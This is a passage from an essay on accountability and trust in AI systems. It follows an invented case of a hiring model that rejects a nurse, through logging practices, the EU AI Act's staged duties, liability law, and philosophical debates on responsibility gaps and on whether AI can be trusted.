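If the vendor adds an agent that writes to applicants and books interviews, the log has to cover its actions too. Al-Refai and colleagues, who surveyed agents in settings such as power grids and vehicles, call for traceable tool use, versioned policies, documented changes to the agent's memory and tamper-evident logs. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to store in each entry a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the fingerprints that follow. This method can't detect events that nobody logged.

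### Event recorders, internal audits and incident reports

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots have an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record what the robot senses and relevant parts of its internal state. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018), they argue that people trust airliners partly because the industry has tough safety certification and robust, publicly visible accident investigations. They suggest a similar investigating body for driverless cars.

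IEEE 7001 bases transparency for investigators on the recorder, but specifies only in general terms what the device must do. Recording why a robot did something is harder, because it requires access to the control system's internal processes. The robot's ordinary software interface usually doesn't expose these, so a hospital that bought a robot could not easily fit such a recorder itself.

The comparison with aviation works less well for hiring software. Everyone notices a plane crash, but an applicant can't tell an unfair rejection from a fair one, so nobody knows to check the log. A vendor has to look for these failures, which makes routine audits more useful here than recorders.

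Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Before a release, auditors employed by the firm but outside the product team define the scope of the audit, map who was involved, collect documents such as model cards, test the system, and then weigh its risks. For the hiring model, they could test it on thousands of pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career gap. Internal auditors can see code and data that outsiders can't, but the firm pays their salaries and usually decides whether anyone else reads the report.

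Incident reports cover failures that testing missed. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains that under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must first inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the relevant authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of discrimination in hiring could qualify, but someone would have to detect the pattern before it could be reported.

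### Trust as a set of test results

Standards for trustworthy AI mostly disregard people's feelings of trust. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines trustworthiness as the ability to verifiably meet stakeholders' expectations. Engineers can test for this, but only after deciding whose expectations count. For example, when a hospital chain uses AI to screen job applicants, the chain expects a shorter list, while a nurse who applies expects a fair reading of her CV.

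NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide from 2023, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. It organises the work of managing risk into four functions. For the hiring model, *map* would mean establishing what the scores are for and whom they affect, and *measure* would include comparing error rates for different groups. *Manage* means deciding how to respond to the results, including whether to withdraw the product. *Govern* covers the policies and assigned responsibilities needed to carry out the other three.

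The framework doesn't set the level of risk that a firm may accept. Two vendors could both follow it and find that their models reject older applicants eight percentage points more often than equally qualified younger ones, yet one could decide to sell its model and the other could decide not to. Each vendor would at least have a record that it knew about the disparity.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, arrangements with suppliers and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, which makes certification useful for marketing. But the certificate covers how the organisation works and doesn't guarantee the quality of the models it sells.

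Retraining weakens any standard that relies on testing because, as Winfield and Jirotka point out, verification typically assumes that the system's behaviour will not change afterwards. Quarterly releases are easier to handle than continuous learning because engineers can test each release. Al-Refai and colleagues find no standardised way to evaluate the trustworthiness of agents across the engineering fields they surveyed. They recommend graded certification like that used in aviation and car safety.

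All these tests concern grounds for reliance. Trust, as Baier meant it, depends more on whether the vendor would admit to a fault it could easily hide, which is much harder to measure.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name, from *deployers*, who use it professionally. In the invented case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital chain is the deployer. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use in Annex III.

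Most of the duties that would help the nurse do not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards that show providers how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

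| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| Make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Documentation, logging, instructions and oversight for Annex III uses, including hiring | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
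| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission says the disclosure duty that already applies covers systems that people interact with directly. If the vendor's agent writes to the nurse about the gap in her CV, she must be able to tell that she is dealing with AI. For another year, though, the AI Act does not require anyone to tell her about the model that rejects her. The EU's data protection law already gives people some rights over fully automated decisions, including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Felzmann and colleagues report that legal scholars have long disputed how much explanation this requires.

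From December 2027, the vendor must draw up technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies, and keep it for ten years. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. For hiring systems, the vendor generally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the model before sale.

The rule on logs is less specific than the worked example above. Under *Article 12*, as reproduced by the European Commission, high-risk systems must allow events to be recorded automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The article has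 no such list for hiring, so it doesn't expressly require anyone to log a threshold or the name of the person who set it.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have a matching duty. Both duties are subject to other law, especially data protection law, which discourages firms from storing thousands of CVs indefinitely. A nurse who learned in November that a model had scored her in March might find that the provider and the deployer had both deleted the logs and claimed that six months was enough.

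The Act's transparency rules are mainly meant to help deployers. The provider must design the system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*), and must supply instructions for use. The provider must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. Machine-readable logs that the hospital chain couldn't decipher would not satisfy this duty.

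The hospital chain has its own duties, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the amended text. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must tell applicants that they are subject to the system. A recruiter who sees only applicants scoring above 60 can hardly oversee the rejection of those below, so the chain would probably have to change its settings or assign someone to review rejected applications. If the hospitals are public bodies, or private ones providing public services, they must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

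The AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* gives the nurse herself a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The July amendments didn't postpone this article. But it covers only the high-risk uses in Annex III, and the rules that classify those uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so she probably can't rely on it before then. It is also unclear how much the hospitals would have to tell her. A statement that her application "scored below our threshold" describes the system's role but leaves out the gap, which is the part she could contest.

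The benefits could come later still, because the high-risk duties won't apply to a system put on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell early and to describe later changes as minor. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining a model on new data every quarter counts as a significant design change, and their decision will determine how soon the Act applies to many hiring products.

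### Product liability and a California rule

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes developers liable without proof of fault if a defect causes certain kinds of harm. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise later through updates it controls, or because it failed to supply updates needed for safety. This fits machine-learning systems better than the 1985 directive, which focused on the moment of sale.

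Its rules on evidence give manufacturers a commercial reason to keep good records. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a patient in a hospital corridor. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Even if the manufacturer has no records to disclose, the court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

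The directive gives the nurse much less. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people harmed in other ways to obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

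California has gone further on hiring records. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related data for at least four years, compared with a minimum of six months for logs in the EU. This includes the data that went into and came out of a decision, and any data used to customise a system for a particular employer. The regulations also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. An engineer's test report on career gaps could therefore help or harm the employer's defence, depending on how the employer responded to it.

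### A legal duty without the evidence

Under the EU's rules, the nurse asks the hospital chain for an explanation, but most of the records she needs are elsewhere. Piernot describes this as a general problem in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong* (November 2026). Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, configuration or thresholds that shaped a particular result. If the service's owner has since replaced the model, it can be impossible to tell which version produced the contested decision.

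The hospital chain knows that the nurse scored 52 against a threshold of 60. The vendor knows about the eleven points, if it kept the right release. Only the language model's supplier knows whether it changed the model in February. The chain's lawyers can write her a truthful letter from what they have, but they can't explain why a two-year gap outweighed fifteen years' experience.

Contracts can close part of this gap. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of hiring systems and their suppliers to specify in writing the information, technical access and assistance that the providers need to comply. A useful agreement would give the vendor notice before any change to the language model and let the vendor keep a fixed version for a stated period. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

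That requirement covers the vendor and its suppliers, but not the vendor's contract with the hospital chain. The chain gets the instructions for use and its share of the logs, and must negotiate for anything more. It would do well to ask for logs it can export, a deadline for answering questions about individual decisions, and a right to have an independent auditor test the software release that made them. A single hospital chain may have little bargaining power. Winfield and Jirotka observe that governments can spread a standard along a whole supply chain by making compliance a condition of public contracts. Public hospitals that buy jointly could do the same by requiring, for example, level 4 transparency for investigators under IEEE 7001.

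The July 2026 amendments strengthened the duty to share evidence. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to give the company adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. National authorities will be able to fine firms that breach these duties or the rule on written agreements. For hiring systems, neither the duties nor the fines apply before December 2027. The original provider will owe no such cooperation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough to do so. The company would then have to obtain the information by agreement or find another supplier.

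Public bodies can also obtain records that the nurse can't. The nurse could complain to a body that enforces equality law. Under the amended Act, that body can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI products, which can demand it from the provider or deployer. Market surveillance authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report points out that enforcement can begin in practice only where member states have set up these authorities. This route also covers only records that somebody created or kept under the Act. If the hospital chain never recorded who set the threshold at 60, the equality body can't get the name through a document request.

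## Arguments about who answers for an AI system

Even a complete record of who did what to the nurse's application wouldn't settle who ought to answer for the outcome. Philosophers were arguing about this well before machine learning became common. Some think computers make it hard to find the people at fault, while others think nobody is at fault for certain outcomes.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

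In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum warned that as organisations handed more of their work to computers, there would be more harm that no one answered for. She based accountability on blame and, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, held that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. Accountable people, in her view, step forward to answer for such harm. She described four barriers that keep people from doing so.

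*Many hands* makes it hard to tell who caused a harm. No single person in a software firm makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, the modules depend on other companies' programs, and the hardware may have failed too. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Treating *bugs* as inevitable makes it hard to find anyone at fault, because a programmer who makes an unavoidable error seems to have done nothing wrong. *Blaming the computer* draws attention away from human causes, because people tend to look less hard for them once they have one explanation. Nissenbaum compared the computer to a bullet, which helps to cause a death without intending it. *Ownership without liability* is a barrier to accountability even when everyone knows who was at fault. Software firms claimed strong property rights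 in their products but used licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products did.

She proposed two main remedies. The first was an explicit, industry-wide standard of care that would define competent development, so that a firm that skipped a required test could no longer call the resulting bug unavoidable. The second was strict liability, which would make the producer pay for harm without proof of fault, so victims wouldn't have to work out which of the many people involved had made the mistake.

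Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist, replied in the same issue of the journal with the four-page *Sources of error and accountability in computer systems* (1996). A later critic, Shay David, accepts the standard of care but rejects strict liability as unjust for software. *Opening the sources of accountability* distinguishes two kinds of bug. In the first, the program fails to do what everyone knows it should, for example because it mismanages memory. In the second, the world differs from the designers' model of it, as when an American missile warning system mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. David thinks developers should answer more fully for the first kind than for the second, and he would rely on open code, sensible licences and a standard of care that developers impose on themselves.

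David's distinction is a reasonable guide to blame. It is less clear why it should decide who pays, since strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The distinction also fits learned models badly. Nobody specified what the hiring model should do with a career gap, so the eleven-point deduction, if it fits the distinction at all, falls on the same side as the moon example. Yet the vendor could have found the deduction in an afternoon by comparing pairs of CVs.

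### The barriers after machine learning

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), Nissenbaum and three co-authors keep the four barriers from her earlier work but argue that machine learning has made each one harder to overcome.

More people now take part in building and running a system. One group frames the task and chooses the data, another picks a type of model, others train many versions and select the "best" by some measure, and others monitor it in use. Bias can enter with the data and grow at later stages. Bought-in models repeat the problem, because each is itself the work of many hands. The supplier of the vendor's language model built it for no particular use, and could share the blame if it never specified which uses were suitable. It is also harder to say who is owed an account, because the model put every applicant with a career gap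 at greater risk but harmed only some of them. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

Blaming bugs has become a more plausible excuse because statistical models make errors even when everyone has done their job. Experts usually suspect that a model with perfect accuracy has fitted its training data too closely. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time. If it misses a tumour, its developers can say that they expected some misses. If it does much worse in use than in testing, they can call that a bug, though the cause may be that they didn't test it on patients like those it is now used on.

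Developers may also use the same figure to deflect blame, treating a 6% error rate as a fact about the system although people decided that 6% was acceptable. Cooper and colleagues note that a firm could switch between this excuse and blaming a bug. If a patient won't accept the overall rate as a reason for her own missed tumour, the firm can call the miss a bug, and if she rejects that too, it can reply that the model performed to specification. A firm can also blame chance. Changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a tumour detector performs, and the firm can attribute the resulting errors to randomness instead of to its decision not to try other orders.

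On ownership, Cooper and colleagues add that firms cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that makers of robots and driverless cars shift blame onto users. They still recommend standards of care, with audits at every stage of development. They also recommend strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contribute, so that those best placed to prevent the harm bear the "bad luck". The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to physical injury but not to the loss of a job.

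They find some encouragement in research on fairness, where many computer scientists set about reducing discrimination rather than accepting it as an unavoidable effect of biased data. This suggests that what counts as inevitable depends partly on what colleagues will excuse. However, this evidence is about researchers, and vendors trying to close a sale may excuse more.

The largest change from 1996 concerns accountability itself. Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's blame-based account with Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum. They say that being to blame for harm is almost always sufficient to make someone an accountable actor, but they don't say it is necessary. They allow that a forum may call on people who were not directly responsible because they have money, can explain what happened or hold a senior position. This matters a good deal if no one is to blame for some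 harms.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines can cause harms for which nobody is responsible. He starts with ordinary machines, where the operating manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who uses a candle as intended and burns the house down is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A manual gives the user control by describing what the machine will do, but nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour in use.

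His argument can be put in three steps:

1. It is just to blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had control over it.
2. When a machine learns in use, neither its makers nor its operators can foresee or control some of what it does.
3. So nobody is justly to blame for those outcomes.

Matthias describes a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child. A programmer can inspect every line of an ordinary program and correct the faulty one, but a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. A system that learns by trial and error must make errors to improve, so its errors are not defects that someone failed to remove.

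He thinks constant supervision would not solve the problem. He discusses a program for diagnosing lung cancer that is meant for places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He also thinks society is unwilling to give up such machines, so it must either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with the gap.

### The decision to deploy

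*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* surveys philosophers' disagreements about whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they matter, and whether anyone can fill them. One common reply is to blame people for earlier decisions, such as selling the lift, even if nobody chose to strand the executive.

This reply reveals an ambiguity in Matthias's argument. To "foresee" an outcome can mean foreseeing the particular event or only the kind of event. If it means the particular event, the first premise is false, because we blame a driver who speeds past a school even though the driver can't foresee which child will step into the road. If it means only the kind of event, the first premise is plausible but the second is doubtful. The maker of a lift that learns by trial and error can foresee that it will sometimes leave people waiting too long. Matthias's own explanation of why these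 machines must err is a good reason to think their makers expect errors.

He anticipates part of this. In a footnote he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual didn't warn of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". In another, he says a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, guarantees nothing about a particular error and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But a decision to release a product usually rests on figures like these, and it is fair to ask whoever approves a lift that performs badly 3% of the time why they accepted that rate.

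The hiring model is an easier case than the lift, because the vendor can test each quarterly release before it scores anyone. If the vendor failed to look for an effect of career gaps, it had enough control to do so but didn't make the effort.

The reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose the vendor's agent, which writes to applicants about gaps in their CVs, keeps notes on their answers and gradually comes to treat one common phrase as a sign of dishonesty. The vendor had tested the agent carefully, told the hospitals about the remaining risks, and had no reason to expect this. Deploying the agent may have been reasonable, in which case it's hard to find anyone to blame. Matthias compares such cases to a NASA technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. That seems right about blame,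 but the next vendor whose agent does this will have been warned and can't use the same excuse.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias noticed only one of four gaps, which are shown here with examples from the hiring case.

| Gap | What is missing | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed for wrongdoing | Everyone involved has an excuse for the rejection |
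| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A recruiter can't tell the nurse why she scored 52 |
| Public accountability | An explanation that a public body owes to citizens | A public hospital relies on a private vendor that outsiders can't scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The vendor's engineers think only about accuracy |

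They also dispute the source of the problem. Bureaucracies and companies have long produced outcomes for which no individual was clearly to blame, so learning machines didn't create the culpability gap. A partly automated car involves a driver, a manufacturer, several software firms, a standards agency, a traffic authority and the other drivers whose data trained the system. Each might have a legitimate excuse for a crash that they could have avoided together. Matthias's second premise can therefore be true of a group even if nothing in the system learns, though learning and opacity make excuses easier to find.

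The remedies differ accordingly. A tool that explains scores would help the recruiter talk to the nurse, but wouldn't make a public hospital publish its contract with the vendor. Publishing the contract wouldn't give an engineer the time or the courage to raise a concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both people who expect better explanations to solve everything and lawyers who would extend liability without saying how anyone's conduct should change. They worry that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care, and that victims will go without compensation.

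They sketch a broader approach called *meaningful human control*: designing the whole system, including its people and institutions, to respond to the relevant human reasons and capacities. The aim is attractive, but much depends on whose reasons are relevant, since a system could respond very well to the hospital chain's reasons while ignoring the nurse's.

### Answering without fault

Even where Matthias is right about blame, someone can still be accountable in Bovens's sense, because that doesn't depend on having done wrong. For example, an airline can be made to explain a delay caused by fog.

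*From bad calls to system errors*, an article on automated refereeing in sport, distinguishes responsibility for a wrong call from the procedure for challenging it. Responsibility may be spread over the people who operated the technology, applied the rules and approved the equipment, even when the procedure is clear. The article reserves the phrase "error without accountability" for an error that everyone recognises but that nobody has a clear process for explaining, contesting or correcting. By that standard, the nurse's main problem is that she has nowhere to take her complaint, which could be fixed without first solving the philosophical puzzle.

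The philosophers Nyholm and Lang, with a co-author, argue that medical AI whose workings doctors can't inspect does create gaps in responsibility, and that the people involved should volunteer to take on some moral responsibility for things that aren't strictly their fault. Good doctors and good companies sometimes do this, but it is weak as a general solution because a vendor can decline.

A more serious worry is that it's unfair to impose consequences on people who did nothing wrong. This is persuasive against punishing an engineer or damaging her reputation, but much less so against requiring a firm that profits from the model to reconsider the nurse's application, correct the error and pay for the damage. The firm, unlike the nurse, can insure itself or raise its prices. But compensation has limits too, because a firm acting reasonably in its own interest might keep paying claims if that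 costs less than testing for bias.

### Blame for the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed, whereas Matthias worries that nobody will be to blame. She studied several well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails and so protects the technology's reputation, even though that person often had only limited control over what happened.

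*Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about Madeleine Elish's idea of the same name, puts the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car accident in the same position as the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner. Designers often describe such people as a reassurance. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the phrase "human in the loop" suggests that human judgment can always override automation, but in practice control is spread across many people, and legal ideas of responsibility haven't kept up.

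The hiring case could easily go the same way. Suppose the hospital chain responds to the EU's oversight rules by asking one recruiter to approve every rejection, and sends her four hundred a day. She can see the scores but not the reasons for them, and her manager complains when she falls behind. If a court later finds discrimination, her name will be on every decision. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* calls oversight in medicine superficial if the person in charge lacks training, time, information about the system or the authority to challenge its output. The same test works for hiring, and the recruiter lacks at least three of the four through no fault of her own.

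An essay published by AIhub extends Elish's argument to cases where no failure occurs. The nearest human also does much of the corrective work that prevents failures, and the system gets the credit. If a recruiter notices that the software has misread a column of dates and quietly fixes the error, the vendor's product looks more reliable than it is.

Elish's evidence comes from a small number of famous accidents, so it can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. An operator with limited control still has some control, so one who was watching television bears some responsibility, even if the designers gave her an impossible job. But Elish's idea fits well with the arguments about responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's point that people who find no proper target for their anger may want a scapegoat, and the nearest human is usually the easiest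 to find.

### What falls to the individual engineer

These arguments support some personal duties, but narrower ones than the codes of ethics might suggest. An engineer at the vendor answers for what she controlled: the tests she ran or skipped, the results she reported, and anything she signed. If she found the effect of career gaps and told her manager, who released the model anyway, the manager bears most of the blame for the release. Whether she should then go further depends on her duty to the public, which the lack of a licensing board doesn't remove.

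In *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) insist that AI is no substitute for engineering judgment, much as the licensing bodies do. An engineer who checks a beam calculated with an AI tool can exercise that judgment because she understands beams and can reject the result. No single engineer at the vendor understands or controls the hiring product in that way.

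Some of the duties must therefore be shared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Ladd wanted responsibility to be mainly about fulfilling the duties of one's role, rather than about blame and punishment. On this view, one person's responsibility doesn't cancel another's, so if ten engineers each knew about the career gap, each had a full duty to mention it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that engineers find it difficult to discuss with one another, systematically, the purpose of what they are building. Requiring the team to meet before each release and agree on what the score is for would be a modest start.

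Other duties belong to the firm because only the firm can carry them out. An engineer can't compensate every rejected applicant, keep old versions of a model for years, or order her employer to answer a regulator. The article on medical decisions similarly makes clinicians responsible for verifying important outputs and explaining their reasoning, and hospitals responsible for selecting systems, monitoring them and managing versions. It treats the two sets of duties as connected but not interchangeable.

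Requiring one named person to approve each release would help, since a forum could then question that person about the decision to deploy. But if the person can't refuse approval, delay a launch or see all the test results, the firm has merely created a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a decision they had little control over.

### Agents that give accounts

A 1979 IBM presentation slide, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), states that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Companies have let computers make such decisions anyway. Cranefield and Oren, who want software agents to take part in accountability, question, at least in part, the claim that computers can never be held accountable.

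Cranefield and Oren draw on research that divides the accountability process into phases of information, debate and judgment. Software could plausibly handle much of the first two. Suppose a vendor's software agent books two applicants into the same interview slot at a hospital. The hospital's calendar agent requests an explanation, the vendor's agent supplies its log and reports that the calendar was out of date, and the calendar agent sends back a better procedure. Cranefield and Oren think such exchanges could improve the system and spread good practice among agents.

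They also report that the word "account" has long been ambiguous. It can mean a financial record kept to a standard or a story that justifies what someone did. An agent built on a language model can easily produce such a story, so the hospital should check the agent's explanation of the double booking against the log.

The comparison with people becomes strained in the judgment phase. Officials in ancient Athens had to justify themselves to an assembly ten times a year, and those who failed could face trial, exile or death. Nothing comparable can happen to a booking agent. Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies the public may expect after a failure: correcting the error, paying compensation, sanctioning those responsible, and making sure it doesn't happen again. An agent could rebook the interview and perhaps change its own procedure, but compensation has to come from somebody with money.

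Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" for a related reason. The phrase implies that the technology itself should be held accountable, although it has no moral agency, and so draws attention away from the people who develop, own and operate it. Joanna Bryson argues against trusting AI partly out of the same worry that companies will escape responsibility.

The objection doesn't refute Cranefield and Oren's proposal, since they explicitly leave aside accountability within the human organisations that build and deploy AI. An agent that explains itself to another agent needn't replace anyone, but a company could use it that way. Suppose the nurse complains and the hospital chain's agent replies within a minute, explains her score, apologises, and marks the complaint as resolved. She has received an account of a sort, perhaps an accurate one, but nobody at the hospitals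 has had to defend the threshold of 60.

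## Arguments about whether AI can be trusted and whether openness earns trust

The agent's reply to the nurse may have been accurate, but she still has to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether software is the kind of thing anyone can trust, and AI guidelines give little help. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) compared roughly 100 of them and found that they linked trustworthiness to transparency, safety, privacy, fairness, economic growth and much else, with no single principle common to all. An engineer whose manager asks for "trustworthy AI" would learn little from these documents about which qualities it needs.

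### Relying on AI without trusting it

In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives two arguments against trusting AI, one of which depends on how she defines trust. She holds that trust exists only between peers, and that only other software could be a peer of AI. Because software doesn't trust anything, she concludes that nobody can trust AI. The premise that trust requires peers is hard to accept, because small children trust their parents and patients trust surgeons.

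She also argues, independently of the definition, that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task and can hold its makers to account when it does damage. She doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, because societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, even though the brains of the people who run them are much harder to inspect than software. She wrote that after every death caused by a driverless car up to 2018, the public had learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did.

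An engineer who followed Bryson would record who wrote which code, when and why, and which data and software libraries the team used. She would test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. The firm would be liable for any damage unless it could prove it had taken this care. This rule is milder than the strict liability Cooper and colleagues recommend, since a careful vendor would owe the nurse nothing. Banks are also a less reassuring example than they seem, because hardly any senior bankers in the United States or Britain went to prison after the 2008 financial crisis, though their banks had kept plenty of records.

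Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion by testing AI against three philosophical accounts of trust. On all three, people who trust have confidence in the other party, think it competent, and are vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet these conditions. *Rational* accounts require nothing more, because they treat trust as a prediction. *Affective* accounts, such as Baier's, also require good will. *Normative* accounts require the trusted party to have a commitment that it ought to honour and can deserve blame for breaking. Ryan thinks AI meets neither requirement, because it feels nothing for the people who depend on it and can't be morally responsible for what it does.

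Ryan thinks the remaining account, the rational one, describes only reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but he isn't trustworthy. A vendor that tests for bias only because it fears a lawsuit is in much the same position. Bryson would presumably accept such reliance, and the nurse might too, since she wants a fair reading of her CV whatever the vendor's motives.

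Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and today's models do a far wider range. This weakens his argument less than one might expect, because greater competence helps AI meet the conditions for trust that it could already meet but doesn't show that a system cares about anyone or can deserve blame.

In Ryan's view, an engineer asked to build trustworthy AI has to make the model reliable and be trustworthy herself, as does her firm, because the model can't be trustworthy. Like Bryson, he worries that calling the model trustworthy would help companies escape responsibility.

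Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also opposes applying the idea of trust to AI, but concedes that there are good objections to the position he shares with critics like Ryan. One is that some people do experience trust in AI. Another is that people trust animals and institutions, which aren't persons either. Ryan can answer the first by saying that such trust is misplaced. On institutions, he allows that people may trust a company, either as a body with commitments of its own or as a group of individuals. The objection about animals is harder for him to answer, because he puts a dog that tears up the couch in the same class as a broken computer, and many dog owners would disagree.

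### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that accounts of trustworthiness based on good will or character are too centred on human beings. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no even if the car has no will. On their account, something is trustworthy with regard to a task to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations to do that task.

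Simion and Kelp argue that artefacts acquire obligations from two kinds of function. An artefact's *design function* is what its designers intended it to do. Its *etiological function* is what earlier artefacts of the same kind did that explains why people still make them. People still make knives because earlier knives cut well, so a knife ought to cut even if its designer intended something else. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one prevails. For example, a cancer-detection system deliberately designed to be unable to recognise the simplest tumours works as intended, but it's untrustworthy because such systems exist to recognise tumours.

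On this account, a vendor can't make its model trustworthy just by writing a narrow specification and meeting it. The engineer has to ask what products of this kind are for. Simion and Kelp also hold that context determines which tasks count and how well the system must do them. A physician's patients and her hospital's stakeholders may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy. Likewise, the nurse and the hospital chain could disagree about whether the hiring model is trustworthy without either being mistaken.

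Kelp and Simion reply in *Trustworthy AI* (2024) to a critic who objects that their account implies AI could betray people. They are willing to accept this. They use Katherine Hawley's example of a man who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will bring them tomorrow and may be disappointed if he doesn't, but they have no right to feel betrayed because he never had a duty to bring any. Kelp and Simion conclude that betrayal requires an expectation based on a norm, and AI is subject to norms that come from its functions. This seems to stretch the word "betrayal" too far. A lift that is out of order has also failed to do what it should, but Ryan plausibly lists it among the things that merely disappoint.

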